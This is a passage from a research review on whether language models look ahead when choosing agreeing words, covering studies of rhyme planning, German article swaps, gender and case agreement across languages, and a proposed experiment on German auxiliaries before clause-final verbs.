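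Models appear to plan less strongly for a specific rhyming word than for a rhyming sound. Maar and colleagues tried to steer a couplet towards "night" rather than "light", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than they achieved by steering between rhyme families. They suggest that only larger models may plan for a specific word.

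Researchers trying to repeat the Claude result in small open models have mostly not found a long-range plan. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step, so the model seems to have improvised. The same model sometimes did plan on programming tasks. In one, it wrote a comma because it was going to write a "1" eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", it closed the bracket instead. The comma depended on later content, much as an article depends on the noun that follows it.

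Their definition, however, could never count "an accountant" as planning, because it requires that suppressing the later word also change at least one token between the next token and that word. When the article is the next token and the noun follows directly, there are no tokens in between. A negative result under this definition is therefore not evidence against planning in the choice of articles.

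Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, at first reported a partial replication in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Injecting a feature for "around" raised the probability of that word from about 0.00000005 to 0.46, but only at the last token of the prompt, where "around" was the next word to write. A later correction notes that the same change at the line break had no effect in these models. An intervention one step before the rhyme can't show that a model plans further ahead or test whether the rhyme shapes the words before it.

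The closest follow-ups on agreement itself are Maar and colleagues' test with "is" and "are" and Kim and Lee's work on articles. Both support some role for the coming word, but neither repeats the circuit analysis, so the evidence for the detailed path from noun to article still comes from one family of models.

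## Whether models learn gender agreement as a rule or as stored associations

Hanna and Ameisen's models may have chosen Spanish articles through stored associations between descriptions and articles, without representing the noun. If so, a correct "el" before "pulpo" ("octopus") is little evidence that the model planned the noun. The same doubt applies to German "der", "die" and "das".

A model that relies on stored associations may still use lookahead, depending on what it has stored. Linking a context directly to an article, as in the co-occurrence account, involves no lookahead. But a model could instead have memorised pairs such as "die Gabel" ("the fork") and "der Löffel" ("the spoon"), which would still involve lookahead, as with "an accountant" stored as one unit. A model could also have a perfect rule for gender and apply it only to nouns that are already in the text, which requires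 no lookahead.

Some memorising is unavoidable, because a German noun's meaning doesn't determine its gender. But a rule would greatly reduce how much a model has to store. For 10,000 nouns in four cases, it would need 10,000 genders and one table of twelve articles, instead of 40,000 separate articles. A rule would also make lookahead easier, since the model could write "die" before choosing between "Gabel" and another feminine noun, such as "Schere" ("scissors").

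All the experiments below test agreement rather than lookahead, because the trigger is already in the model's input when the researchers test the agreeing form.

### Swapping German articles

Drechsel and colleagues used German articles to test whether language models learn surface associations without using the rules behind them (the memorisation hypothesis) or generate text from internal representations of abstract rules (the rule-encoding hypothesis). German suits this test because unrelated combinations of gender and case share articles such as "der".

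Their method comes from *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025), which introduced it to find and reduce social biases in models. The researchers hide the article in a sentence that has "der" before a masculine subject. They then compute the *gradient* for "der", which lists how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its loss on "der", and the gradient for a wrong article, such as "die". The difference between the two gradients, $\mathbf g_{\Delta}$, indicates which weights training would have to change for the model to prefer the other article.

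A small network then learns to squeeze this information through a single number, $h$:

$$h=\tanh(\mathbf w_e^{\top}\mathbf g_{A}+b_e),\qquad \mathbf g_{\Delta}\approx h\,\mathbf w_d+\mathbf b_d$$

Here $\mathbf g_A$ is the gradient for the wrong article, and $\mathbf w_e$, $b_e$, $\mathbf w_d$ and $\mathbf b_d$ are the network's learned parameters. Ideally, $h$ is near 1 for swaps in one direction, near −1 for swaps in the other, and near 0 for the ten combinations of gender and case that aren't part of the swap. The vector $\mathbf w_d$ has one entry for each weight in the model. Adding a multiple of the network's output to the model's weights should make the model favour one article over the other.

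Drechsel and colleagues trained a separate network for each swap, using between 16,000 and 61,000 Wikipedia sentences for each combination of gender and case. A program labelled the sentences, and about 83% of the labels were correct in a manual check of 20 sentences per combination. The six language models had between 109 million and 3.2 billion parameters.

Suppose the swap teaches a model to write "die" instead of "der" before masculine subjects. The table shows the German articles again, with the changes expected elsewhere under each hypothesis.

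| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der → die (trained) | den → die (rule) | dem → der (rule) | des → der (rule) |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der → die (spillover) | der → die (spillover) |

If the change makes the model treat masculine nouns as feminine, the other masculine articles should change too. If it affects only the trained combination of gender and case, that would fit a narrower rule. But if the model has simply learned to replace "der" with "die", it should also do so for feminine nouns in the dative and genitive, where "der" is correct.

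The results were mixed. All the models showed some spillover, but its size varied a great deal. These are three of the larger effects, as increases in the average probability of "die" in percentage points:

| Model | Trained combination | Other combinations with "der" |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | feminine genitive: 1.85 | feminine dative: 1.40; masculine nominative: 0.66 |
| ModernGBERT | masculine nominative: 10.67 | feminine dative: 7.28; feminine genitive: 3.09 |
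| EuroBERT | masculine nominative: 7.36 | feminine dative: 0.48; feminine genitive: 0.25 |

In EuroBERT, the change stayed mostly where the researchers had trained it. Most effects in the study were much smaller than these, often under one percentage point, because Drechsel and colleagues allowed only changes that preserved at least 99% of a model's general language performance.

The results of the opposite swap, from "die" to "der" before subjects, conflicted most clearly with a rule. Treating feminine nouns as masculine should turn the feminine dative "der" into "dem", so "der" should become less likely there, but it became more likely in every model except Llama-3.2-3B. Although "des" was not part of the swap, it became more likely before masculine nouns in the genitive, as a rule would predict, but also before neuter nouns.

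Drechsel and colleagues conclude that a strict rule can't explain these results and that models rely at least partly on memorised associations. They also tentatively suggest that larger models may memorise less, since the largest of the six showed the least spillover, though even that model is tiny by current standards.

A weakness of this method is that some spillover could occur even in a model that follows a rule. Training teaches the network to output no change when it receives a gradient from one of the ten other combinations, which mostly affects how it computes $h$. It doesn't teach the network to find a vector $\mathbf w_d$ that preserves the model's predictions for those combinations, and once the researchers add the change to the weights, it affects every sentence.

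Four of the six models fill in a gap using the whole sentence. The other two, GermanGPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, generate text from left to right, so Drechsel and colleagues added a marker for the gap and a classifier that chooses among the six articles. The classifier receives the average of the hidden states at the three positions after the gap in GermanGPT-2 and the five after it in Llama, and these positions usually include the noun. The classifier was not very accurate. So even for these two models, the study shows how well an article can be matched to a noun already in the text, not how the model chooses an article before the noun appears.

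### What shared weights can show

Drechsel and colleagues also compared the 1,000 weights with the largest entries in $\mathbf w_d$ for different swaps. For each pair of articles, they report the highest overlap between any two swaps. Averaged over the six models, this maximum ranged from 75.1% for "das" and "des" to 89.9% for "der" and "dem", compared with 38.9% in a control group of swaps that involved four different articles. They take this as further evidence for memorisation, because swaps between the same two articles used mostly the same weights even when the grammar differed.

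But a model that follows a rule should show this overlap too. Write $z_{\text{der}}$ for the score that the model gives "der" before softmax. The loss on "der" is

$$L(\text{der})=-z_{\text{der}}+\log\sum_{w}e^{z_w}$$

The sum is the same for every target word, so it cancels when we subtract the loss on "die":

$$L(\text{der})-L(\text{die})=z_{\text{die}}-z_{\text{der}}$$

The gradient difference therefore measures how each weight affects the gap between the scores of "die" and "der", whether the noun is a masculine subject or a feminine dative. However a model determines the right article, it eventually has to raise one of these scores relative to the other, and it can use the same late weights each time. Drechsel and Herbold excluded the prediction layers from their method but included the embeddings. In models that use one matrix for both embeddings and output scores, the entries for "der"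 and "die" could be among the top 1,000 weights. It would help to know which layers these weights are in.

The control group offers a better test, because some of its swaps make the same grammatical change with different words. Replacing "die" with "das" in the accusative turns a feminine article into a neuter one, and so does replacing "der" with "dem" in the dative. If a model had one abstract switch for gender, these two swaps should share many weights. Their overlap is at most the group's maximum, which was about 27% in three models and about 50% in the other three. This is some evidence against a single switch, but weights close to the output could have filled most of the 1,000 places, leaving few for the switch's weights.

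Other researchers have drawn the opposite conclusion from overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) examines individual numbers in the hidden states, called units. For each of 67 grammatical patterns in English, the researchers found the 1% of units whose values differed most between correct and incorrect sentences. Different types of agreement, such as between "this" and "book" or between "dogs" and "bark", shared 15 to 23% of these units with each other, but only 6 to 8% with other patterns. The researchers conclude that agreement is a meaningful category in the models.

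The two inferences are less contradictory than they look. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared patterns that involve different words, so a shared output can't easily explain the overlap, which makes it better evidence of something abstract. It isn't conclusive, though, because some of the overlap may come from a general response to anything unexpected. The agreement units also overlapped by 13.3% with units that responded when the researchers replaced a noun or verb with an unsuitable one.

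### Grammatical features shared across languages

If models only stored associations between words, a representation learned in one language should help little in another. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 languages in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a hidden state into a few active features, much as transcoders do for the MLP. They also trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as gender and number in each language.

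For each property and language, the researchers picked the 32 features that most influenced the probe. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. When the researchers switched off every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to guessing. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%.

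These probes received the sum of the hidden states over a whole sentence, so a probe for gender could use the noun, its article and any adjectives. The results show that the models represent gender similarly across languages, but they don't show at what point in the sentence the models do so.

Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often switched the translation from singular to plural, or from masculine to feminine, and rarely affected the other properties they checked. For some properties, changing one feature wasn't enough to switch the translation. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's output.

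Even if a model uses the same feature for "feminine" in several languages, it still has to learn the gender of each noun in each language. "Spoon", for example, is masculine in German ("der Löffel") and feminine in French ("la cuillère"). In English, gender mostly appears in pronouns for people, so a feature that English shares with French may have more to do with whether a person is male or female than with the grammatical gender of nouns.

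*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether agreement in different languages depends on the same representation. It covers four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters and fifteen languages in total. One of the patterns it examines is subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".

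They searched for a single direction $\mathbf a$ in the hidden states that controls the verb. Let $\mathbf b$ be the hidden state for the sentence with "man" and $\mathbf s$ the one for the sentence with "men", at the same layer and position. The intervention copies only the component along $\mathbf a$:

$$\mathbf b'=\mathbf b+\big((\mathbf s-\mathbf b)^{\top}\mathbf a\big)\,\mathbf a$$

Training chooses $\mathbf a$ so that the model now prefers "are" after "The man near the cabinet". Boguraev and colleagues then used a direction they had found in one language to change the verb in another, for example from Italian "è" ("is") to "sono" ("are"). They did the same with pronouns, as in "Mary lied because she" and "James lied because he".

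A direction found by training might disturb a model generally rather than control agreement. A control experiment tested this by keeping the same subjects but measuring the effect on the choice between unrelated, ungrammatical continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man beside the car". A direction that specifically controls agreement shouldn't affect this choice. The effect in other languages was significantly larger than in this control, for both verbs and pronouns. It was also larger between languages with more similar grammar.

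A list of memorised English subjects and verbs could not produce this result. For number, the direction also mostly worked with continuations the researchers hadn't used to find it, so it is unlikely to be a set of word-for-word translations. They couldn't run this check for pronouns because they had no suitable alternatives to "he" and "she" across the languages.

This is good evidence that models represent number abstractly, but weaker evidence about grammatical gender, because the pronouns referred to people with typically male or female names. Speakers don't have to memorise that Mary is "she" the way German speakers have to memorise that "Gabel" (fork) takes the feminine article "die".

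### Learning the gender of a new noun

A new noun is a better test of grammatical gender, because the model can't have stored its article or the adjectives that go with it. Kim and Lee's invented tokens test the choice between "a" and "an" in a similar way. *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models* (Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina, 2024) created French nouns by averaging the embeddings of two similar words with opposite genders, such as "bague" ("ring", feminine) and "bracelet" (masculine).

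They trained two small models on 80 million words of French Wikipedia. One was a transformer, the design behind current language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. They then gave each model between one and ten sentences with the new noun, such as "j'ai vu la [noun]" ("I saw the [noun]"), and updated only the embeddings, once. Finally, they tested whether the model preferred "verte" to "vert" ("green") after the noun, although the noun had appeared only with an article.

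After one example, the LSTM chose the right adjective 96.5% of the time for masculine nouns and 82.4% for feminine ones. The transformer learned more slowly, reaching 98.0% and 88.6% after five examples. The models could also learn a noun's gender from an adjective and apply it to "lequel" or "laquelle" ("which"). On this task, the LSTM was right about 94 to 95% of the time for both genders after one example, compared with 96.4% for familiar nouns.

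So both models can transfer gender from one kind of agreement to another, which they could not do by storing only the pairing of "la" with the noun. But Sukumaran and colleagues are cautious about calling this an abstract rule, because the update to the transformer also changed the embedding of "le", even when "le" wasn't in the examples. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that the model may group nouns, articles and adjectives by how they occur together, without treating gender as a property of the noun.

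The two explanations may differ little in practice. A model could learn from co-occurrence that "la", "verte" and "laquelle" belong together, and place a new noun in that group after one example. This would work much like a rule. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, likewise attribute the gender information in representations of Spanish and French nouns to the articles and adjectives used with them.

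In an online experiment, 25 native French speakers were less accurate than the models at learning a new noun's gender from one example. They also favoured the masculine. Imperfect generalisation is therefore not a sign that a learner has no rule.

In all four versions of the experiment, the tested word came after the noun. Sukumaran and colleagues used "le" and "la" to teach the gender but never tested the models' choice between them. Their results suggest that a model could use the gender of a noun it had barely encountered, but they don't show whether it would do so before writing the noun.

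### German pronouns, familiar and new

German pronouns also have to match an earlier noun. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026) tested seven models on sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" ("The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends"). "Tierärztin" means a female vet, so the gap needs "sie" ("she"). The models had four options: "er" ("he"), "sie", and the gender-neutral *neopronouns* "xier" and "en", which are recent inventions.

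With no other context, the models almost always used "er" and "sie" correctly. But they almost never chose a neopronoun, even after a gender-neutral phrase such as "dier Tierarzt\*in". They could reproduce a neopronoun when an earlier sentence had used it for the same person.

The models did well on common forms and failed on rare ones, but this is weak evidence of memorisation because a rule would not help much with the rare forms. German speakers have not settled which neopronoun goes with which gender-neutral noun, and a model that has hardly ever encountered "xier" can't deduce it from "dier". Mewes and colleagues allowed for the unsettled usage by accepting either neopronoun, but the models still had to prefer a very rare word to a very common one. The near-zero score may therefore show only that the models hadn't learned the words.

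The results for "er" and "sie" were more revealing when the researchers added sentences about a second person. Accuracy fell sharply, even though the vet sentence still contained "die Tierärztin", which had been enough for nearly perfect accuracy before. Most of the errors repeated the other person's pronoun. Across all the tests with an introductory sentence and up to five sentences about someone else, accuracy averaged 66.5% for "er" and 63.2% for "sie". People got all 600 examples in a sample right.

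The models seem to combine agreement with a tendency to repeat recent pronouns, and this tendency often overrides agreement. If they only applied a rule that matches the pronoun to its noun, the extra sentences should have made no difference. The article "die" in an example at the start of a prompt could likewise make "die" more likely later, whatever noun the model is about to write.

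## Case marking and clause-final verbs in language models

A German noun usually follows its article within a word or two, so a model that looks ahead to the noun doesn't have to look far. A verb that determines the article's case can be much further away. In "Ich habe dem Mann mit dem schweren Koffer am Bahnhof geholfen" ("I helped the man with the heavy suitcase at the station"), seven words separate the first "dem" from "geholfen", the participle that requires the dative. If the sentence ended in "gesehen" ("seen"), the first "dem" would have to be "den".

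In each pair below, the verb at the end determines the form of an earlier word.

| Language | Sentence | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Ich habe dem Mann geholfen. | I have the (dative) man helped | I helped the man. |
| | Ich habe den Mann gesehen. | I have the (accusative) man seen | I saw the man. |
| German | Sie ist nach dem Streit gegangen. | she is after the argument gone | She left after the argument. |
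| | Sie hat nach dem Streit geweint. | she has after the argument cried | She cried after the argument. |
| Japanese | Ken-ga basu-ni notta. | Ken (subject) bus (ni) got-on | Ken got on the bus. |
| | Ken-ga basu-o matta. | Ken (subject) bus (o) waited-for | Ken waited for the bus. |
| Hindi | Usne kapre dhoye. | he (ne) clothes washed | He washed clothes. |
| | Vah kapre dhota hai. | he clothes washing is | He washes clothes. |

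As in the experiment with Hindi speakers, "ne" appears only if the verb has an object and is perfective. *Hindi-Urdu Adposition and Case Supersenses v1.0* (2021) uses "perfective" for a verb that presents an event as completed.

All of these choices are between two forms, so a model only needs to represent a type of verb, such as one that takes the dative.

### Whether the verb or the marker came first

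Suppose a model writes "dem Mann" and, several words later, "geholfen". It may have represented "geholfen" before it wrote "dem", or it may have written "dem" for some other reason and then chosen a verb that takes the dative, which would require no planning.

A model with no lookahead could still write only grammatical sentences. For example, it could write "den" 70% of the time and "dem" 30%, whatever the context, and then choose a verb that takes the matching case. The meaning would suffer, however, because in a context that called for "geholfen", the model would write "den" 70% of the time and then need a verb that takes the accusative, such as "unterstützt" ("supported").

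The mutual information between the case marker $C$ and the verb $V$ shows why finished text can't settle the matter:

$$I(C;V)=H(V)-H(V\mid C)=H(C)-H(C\mid V)$$

Suppose a German sentence can end in one of four equally likely verbs, two that need "dem" ("helfen", "danken") and two that need "den" ("sehen", "rufen"). Seeing the article leaves a reader with two possible verbs instead of four, which reduces the uncertainty about the verb from 2 bits to 1. Knowing the verb reduces a writer's uncertainty about the article by the same amount, from 1 bit to 0. The more a marker helps a reader predict the verb, the more a writer needs to know the verb to choose the marker.

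Ferrer-i-Cancho (2024), in *Predictability maximization and the origins of word order harmony*, uses the same quantity to explain why so many languages put the verb last. Verb-final order is the most common one in 70.6% of language families, and in just under half of individual languages. Let $L$ be the verb and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ the subject, objects and other phrases that belong to it. Each further phrase before the verb changes the information about the verb like this:

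$$I(M_1,\dots,M_{k+1};L)=I(M_1,\dots,M_k;L)+I(M_{k+1};L\mid M_1,\dots,M_k)$$

The last term can't be negative, so the verb is at its most predictable when everything else comes before it. Ferrer-i-Cancho also proves that the subject and objects are never more predictable than the verb, but the proof assumes that they are statistically independent of each other once the verb is known, which is doubtful for real sentences. For example, if John dislikes apples, "John" and "apples" are not independent given "eats". However, putting the verb in the middle puts less strain on memory, because the verb is closer to its subject and objects.

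The theorem concerns someone reading or hearing a sentence. A model writing one has to choose the case markers before it produces the verb, which would have made the choice easy. Verb-final clauses are therefore a demanding test of lookahead, if the experimenter doesn't rely on whether the final verb matches the case markers.

To test whether the model plans the verb before choosing the article or only fits the verb to the article, the experimenter has to intervene before the article. In a context that leads to "dem Mann geholfen", they can replace the model's representation of "geholfen" with that of "unterstützt" at the word before the article. If the planned verb selects the article, "dem" should become "den". Otherwise, the article should stay the same.

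A second intervention measures the reverse effect. The experimenter writes "den" into the text without directly editing the hidden states, then lets the model continue. The share of sentences in which the verb changes shows how strongly the marker affects the model's choice of verb. A model may well show both effects. In that case, the first result is the evidence for lookahead, and the second indicates how weak a correct match between marker and verb is as evidence without the first.

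### Predicting the verb for simultaneous translation

Most work on anticipating final verbs comes from simultaneous translation, where a person or program translates a sentence while the speaker is still talking. *Don't Until the Final Verb Wait* (Grissom, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) gives the example "ich bin mit dem Zug nach Ulm gefahren" ("I traveled by train to Ulm"). "Traveled" comes right after "I" in English, but its German equivalent comes last. The paper's program could therefore wait after each German word, translate what it had, or add a guess at the next word or the final verb.

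To guess the verb, it chose among the 100 most frequent final verbs. Each had its own simple language model, and the program picked the verb $v$ with the highest value of

$$p(v)\prod_{i=1}^{t}p(x_i\mid v,\ \text{the few words before }x_i)$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the words so far. A learning procedure worked out when to trust the guess. By the end of the sentence, the program had a better combined score for speed and quality than word-by-word translation or waiting for the whole sentence. But the researchers used an idealised translator that had access to the correct English sentence, so they had tested the value of guessing and not a usable system.

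One of the program's mistakes illustrates the reverse reading. After "Bundesumweltministerin Merkel hat den Entwurf" ("Federal environment minister Merkel has the draft"), the program predicted "gezeigt" ("shown"), but the sentence ended in "vorgestellt" ("presented"). Both verbs take "hat" and an accusative object, so the wrong verb still agreed with the words already in the sentence.

*Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs* (Grissom, Orita and Boyd-Graber, 2016) measured how often people and programs predict the right verb. Japanese speakers chose among four verb phrases. A classifier trained on words, word pairs and case markers chose among the 50 most common verbs.

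| Who predicted | Language | Options | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with everything except the verb | Japanese | 4 | 81.1% | 25% by guessing |
| People, with the sentence cut at a random point | Japanese | 4 | 54.2% | 25% by guessing |
| Classifier, with everything except the verb | German | 50 | 39.9% | 3.7% for the most frequent verb |
| Classifier, with everything except the verb | Japanese | 50 | 29.9% | 6.05% for the most frequent verb |

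The 2014 method did only slightly better than always choosing the most frequent verb. People's scores can't be compared with the classifier's because people had far fewer options. Some of their wrong answers still made sense, including one verb that all of them chose for the same sentence.

Case markers helped both people and the classifier. In the randomly cut sentences, people were more accurate when a larger share of the phrases had a case marker. Near the end of the sentence, information about case was almost as useful to the classifier as information about every pair of neighbouring words.

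However, the model didn't always use the markers properly. In a separate test with the same four options that people had, it favoured "issue" until "o" appeared after the word for Confucianism, then switched to the correct verb, "strive", with a confidence of 0.74. But that "o" belonged to the verb "study" in an earlier clause. The final marker, "ni", did belong to "strive", and it raised the model's confidence in that verb from 0.79 to 0.90.

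Li, Grissom and Boyd-Graber (2020), in *An Attentive Recurrent Model for Incremental Prediction of Sentence-final Verbs*, replaced the classifier with a neural network. The network was more accurate in both German and Japanese, especially early in the sentence. It was much more accurate than usual after the Japanese particle "to", which marks a quotation and is mostly followed by verbs like "say" and "think". Accuracy also rose after the subject marker "ga" and the object marker "o", but by less. The test was easier than predicting verbs in ordinary German, because the 100 verbs it used cover only 16% of the verb-final German sentences in the collection, compared with 56.8% of the Japanese ones.

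These experiments concern anticipation by a reader who is given the case markers. The person who wrote "den Entwurf" probably had at least some idea of the verb, and the program gets part of that information from the article. A model that writes its own sentence gets no such help. For a test of lookahead, the relevant point is just before the first marker, where prediction from the text is hardest. However, the model only needs to represent what it is going to write itself, rather than guess what somebody else will say.

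Later translation systems mostly learned when to wait. The one in *Learning to Translate in Real-time with Neural Machine Translation* (2016) learned to keep reading German until it got close to the verb, but this worked less well when the verb was very far from the subject, and the system mistranslated "gedeckt" ("covered"). *Hidden Markov Transformer for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2023) describes a system that considers several moments at which to translate each word and estimates its confidence at each. Its confidence in "expect" stayed low until the German "erwarten" arrived. Translation systems can wait to read the verb, but a model that has to write "dem" or "den" can't postpone the article until it has written the verb.

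Large language models can continue any half-finished sentence, so they have made a classifier for 100 verbs largely unnecessary. *Predictive Simultaneous Interpretation* (2024) proposes using a large language model to list continuations of "Watashi wa kinō, tomodachi to" ("Yesterday, with a friend, I"). Its example assigns 40% to "went to see a movie", 30% to "had a meal" and 20% to "went to the park", but these numbers are only illustrative. The 2020 network appears to be the last dedicated predictor of final verbs, and nobody seems to have published a comparable accuracy for a recent language model. The figures of 39.9% and 29.9% are out of date and don't measure what models can do in 2026.

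### Scoring finished sentences

Other researchers have tested what models know about case in verb-final clauses by having them score complete sentences. Rochereau, Sagot and Dupoux (2019), in *Neural language modeling of free word order argument structure*, used German clauses like "dass der Soldat dem Offizier einen Brief schreibt" ("that the soldier writes the officer a letter"). The three noun phrases can appear in any order, though some orders sound odd. From 50 such sentences, the researchers produced 1,800 grammatical versions by changing the order and who does what to whom. They produced another 5,400 ungrammatical versions by using one case twice and leaving out another, as in "der Soldat der Offizier einen Brief schreibt", which has two nominatives.

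They measured how well the scores separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The measure is roughly the chance that a grammatical sentence scores higher than a matching ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Error | People | Word frequencies alone | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Two nominatives | 0.59 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
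| Two accusatives | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Two datives | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The LSTM preferred ungrammatical sentences with two nominatives to grammatical ones, probably because the nominative is the most common case. It did well on double datives, but so did a method that only added up how common each word is. BERT, which predicts missing words, did much better than the LSTM. It also beat people, who scored low because many of the grammatical sentences are bizarre, such as those in which letters write soldiers. People scored 0.99 on the most natural arrangement. Rochereau and colleagues suspect that BERT applies the rules more generally than German speakers do.

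This test measures acceptability. BERT receives the words on both sides of each gap, so it has the verb when it scores "dem". The LSTM reads from left to right, but its score for a sentence includes the verb and everything before it. The test also provides little evidence about whether the verb selects the case. Every verb in it takes the same three cases, and every error repeats one of them, so a model could find the error by comparing the articles alone. Pairs like "helfen", which takes the dative, and "unterstützen", which takes the accusative, would prevent this.

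Kuribayashi, Ito and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models as an Alternative Evaluator of Word Order Hypotheses*, studied Japanese, where nearly any word order is possible as long as the verb comes last. "The teacher gave the student a book" can be "sensei-ga seito-ni hon-o ageta" or, with the objects reversed, "sensei-ga hon-o seito-ni ageta". They trained one model to predict text from left to right and another from right to left, and multiplied the two probabilities of each sentence. They compared the result with people's judgments on about 2,600 pairs of sentences for which at least nine in ten people preferred the same order. The correlation was 0.89 for models that used characters and 0.90 for models that used pieces of words.

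The preferred order also depended on the verb. Across 620 verbs, the rate at which the models preferred "o" before "ni" correlated at 0.91 and 0.88 with the rate in real text. If a left-to-right model had this preference before it wrote the verb, that would suggest lookahead. But the probability of the whole sentence has two parts:

$$\log p(\text{sentence})=\log p(\text{everything before the verb})+\log p(\text{verb}\mid\text{everything before it})$$

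The preference could come entirely from the second part, if "ageta" is more likely after one order than after the other. The right-to-left model starts with the verb, so it doesn't have to anticipate it. The results therefore concern only which complete word orders sound natural. That was all Kuribayashi and colleagues intended, since they wanted a tool for studying word order.

The Hindi tests are closer to the reverse reading, because a model can pass them by fitting the verb to a marker it has been given. In *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), a model receives a subject with "ne" and an object, which can be as long as "their friend's carrot", and should prefer a perfective verb to a habitual one. Without "ne", it should prefer the habitual verb. *UrBLiMP* (2025), a set of tests for closely related Urdu, also keeps "ne" and changes the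 verb, so a model can pass it the same way.

An experimenter could reverse these tests by describing a situation and checking whether the model writes "usne" or "vah" for "he". But if the sentence began with "every day", the model could choose "vah" from those words alone, without anticipating the verb. It would be safer to describe only completed events and vary whether the verb has an object, as in "planted trees" and "crouched".

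### An experiment with "ist" and "hat"

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have decoded or steered a final verb before the model wrote the case marker or auxiliary that depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen tested no verb-final task, and Kim and Lee's map predicts only the word right after the article. Their methods could be adapted to German auxiliaries, and the experiment would require fairly few resources on an open model.

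The main difficulty is that a sentence's meaning can also predict the auxiliary. *Auxiliary selection in German* explains that the choice between "haben" ("have") and "sein" ("be") has a semantic basis and is a matter of degree. Verbs of movement tend to take "sein", so a model could link a story about a journey directly to "ist". The test sentences should therefore come in pairs that describe the same event with different auxiliaries.

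| With "ist" | With "hat" | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sie ist ihrem Freund begegnet. | Sie hat ihren Freund getroffen. | She met her friend. |
| Die Zahl ist gesunken. | Die Zahl hat abgenommen. | The number has fallen. |
| Das Konzert ist losgegangen. | Das Konzert hat angefangen. | The concert has started. |

The prompt then has to determine the final verb without containing it, which can be done with rhyme. Under the title "Wiedersehen" ("Reunion"), a couplet might begin "Ein grauer Tag, es stürmt und regnet, / da" ("A grey day, with storms and rain, / then"). A good second line is "da ist sie ihrem Freund begegnet". If the first line is "Ein schöner Tag, die Tür steht offen" ("A lovely day, the door is open"), the second can be "da hat sie ihren Freund getroffen". Twelve pairs of verbs with 20 first lines for each verb would give 480 prompts. The experimenter should hold back a third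 of them for testing.

Some models retrieve a rhyme only when they reach the end of the line, so the test also needs an easier version, in which the prompt asks for a sentence with the verb "begegnen". The infinitive doesn't reveal the auxiliary, but the model can take the verb from the prompt instead of anticipating it. A model that fails this version either doesn't know the auxiliary or can't use it in time, so its results on the couplets would be hard to interpret.

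The experimenter first measures the preference for "ist" over "hat" after "da", and compares the two contexts:

$$D(c)=\log P(\text{ist}\mid c)-\log P(\text{hat}\mid c),\qquad \Delta=D(c_{\text{begegnet}})-D(c_{\text{getroffen}})$$

Taking the difference removes any general preference for one auxiliary. If $\Delta$ is clearly positive, the auxiliary depends on something in the first line. To check that it depends on the rhyme and not just on the mention of weather, the experimenter can move the rhyming word away from the end of the line, as in "Es stürmt und regnet, ein grauer Tag". The words are the same, but the line ending no longer rhymes with "begegnet", so the effect should mostly disappear if the rhyme was responsible.

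In the next step, decoding, a probe reads the hidden state at "da" and predicts the participle. The probe should also have to distinguish between participles that take the same auxiliary, such as "begegnet" and "gesunken". Otherwise it could succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "ist".

For the causal test, the experimenter computes the average difference between the hidden states for "begegnet" and "getroffen" at the end of the first line and adds it to the hidden state there, much as Maar and colleagues did at the end of a question. This vector might directly make "hat" more likely, so it is better to compute it from couplets with "will" ("wants to"), which end in the infinitives "begegnen" and "treffen" and need neither "hat" nor "ist".

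If the planned verb selects the auxiliary, steering from "begegnet" to "getroffen" should change "ist" to "hat", while steering from "begegnet" to "gegangen" ("gone") should change the last word but not "ist". If steering changes the auxiliary in both cases, it is disturbing the model in some more general way. Finally, the experimenter writes "hat" into the unsteered "regnet" couplets. If the model then breaks the rhyme by ending in "getroffen", it is fitting the verb to the auxiliary. If it writes the ungrammatical "hat sie ihrem Freund begegnet", the rhyme had more influence than the auxiliary, although the model may have retrieved that verb only at the end.

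The same verbs can test object case in subordinate clauses, where the auxiliary comes last. In these main clauses, "ist" comes before the object and already makes a dative more likely. After "Sie erzählt, dass sie am Bahnhof" ("She says that at the station she"), the model can continue with "dem Nachbarn begegnet ist" (dative) or "den Nachbarn getroffen hat" (accusative), which both mean that she met the neighbour. "Nachbarn" has the same form in both cases, so only the article shows which verb the model is preparing for.

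## Experimental designs that separate lookahead from co-occurrence

The German verbs "begegnen" and "treffen" make a good pair for testing auxiliaries. Both mean "meet", but "begegnen" takes "ist" and "treffen" takes "hat", so a model can't choose the right auxiliary from the event alone. Some pairs of nouns also share a meaning but take different articles, so they can test article choice in the same way.

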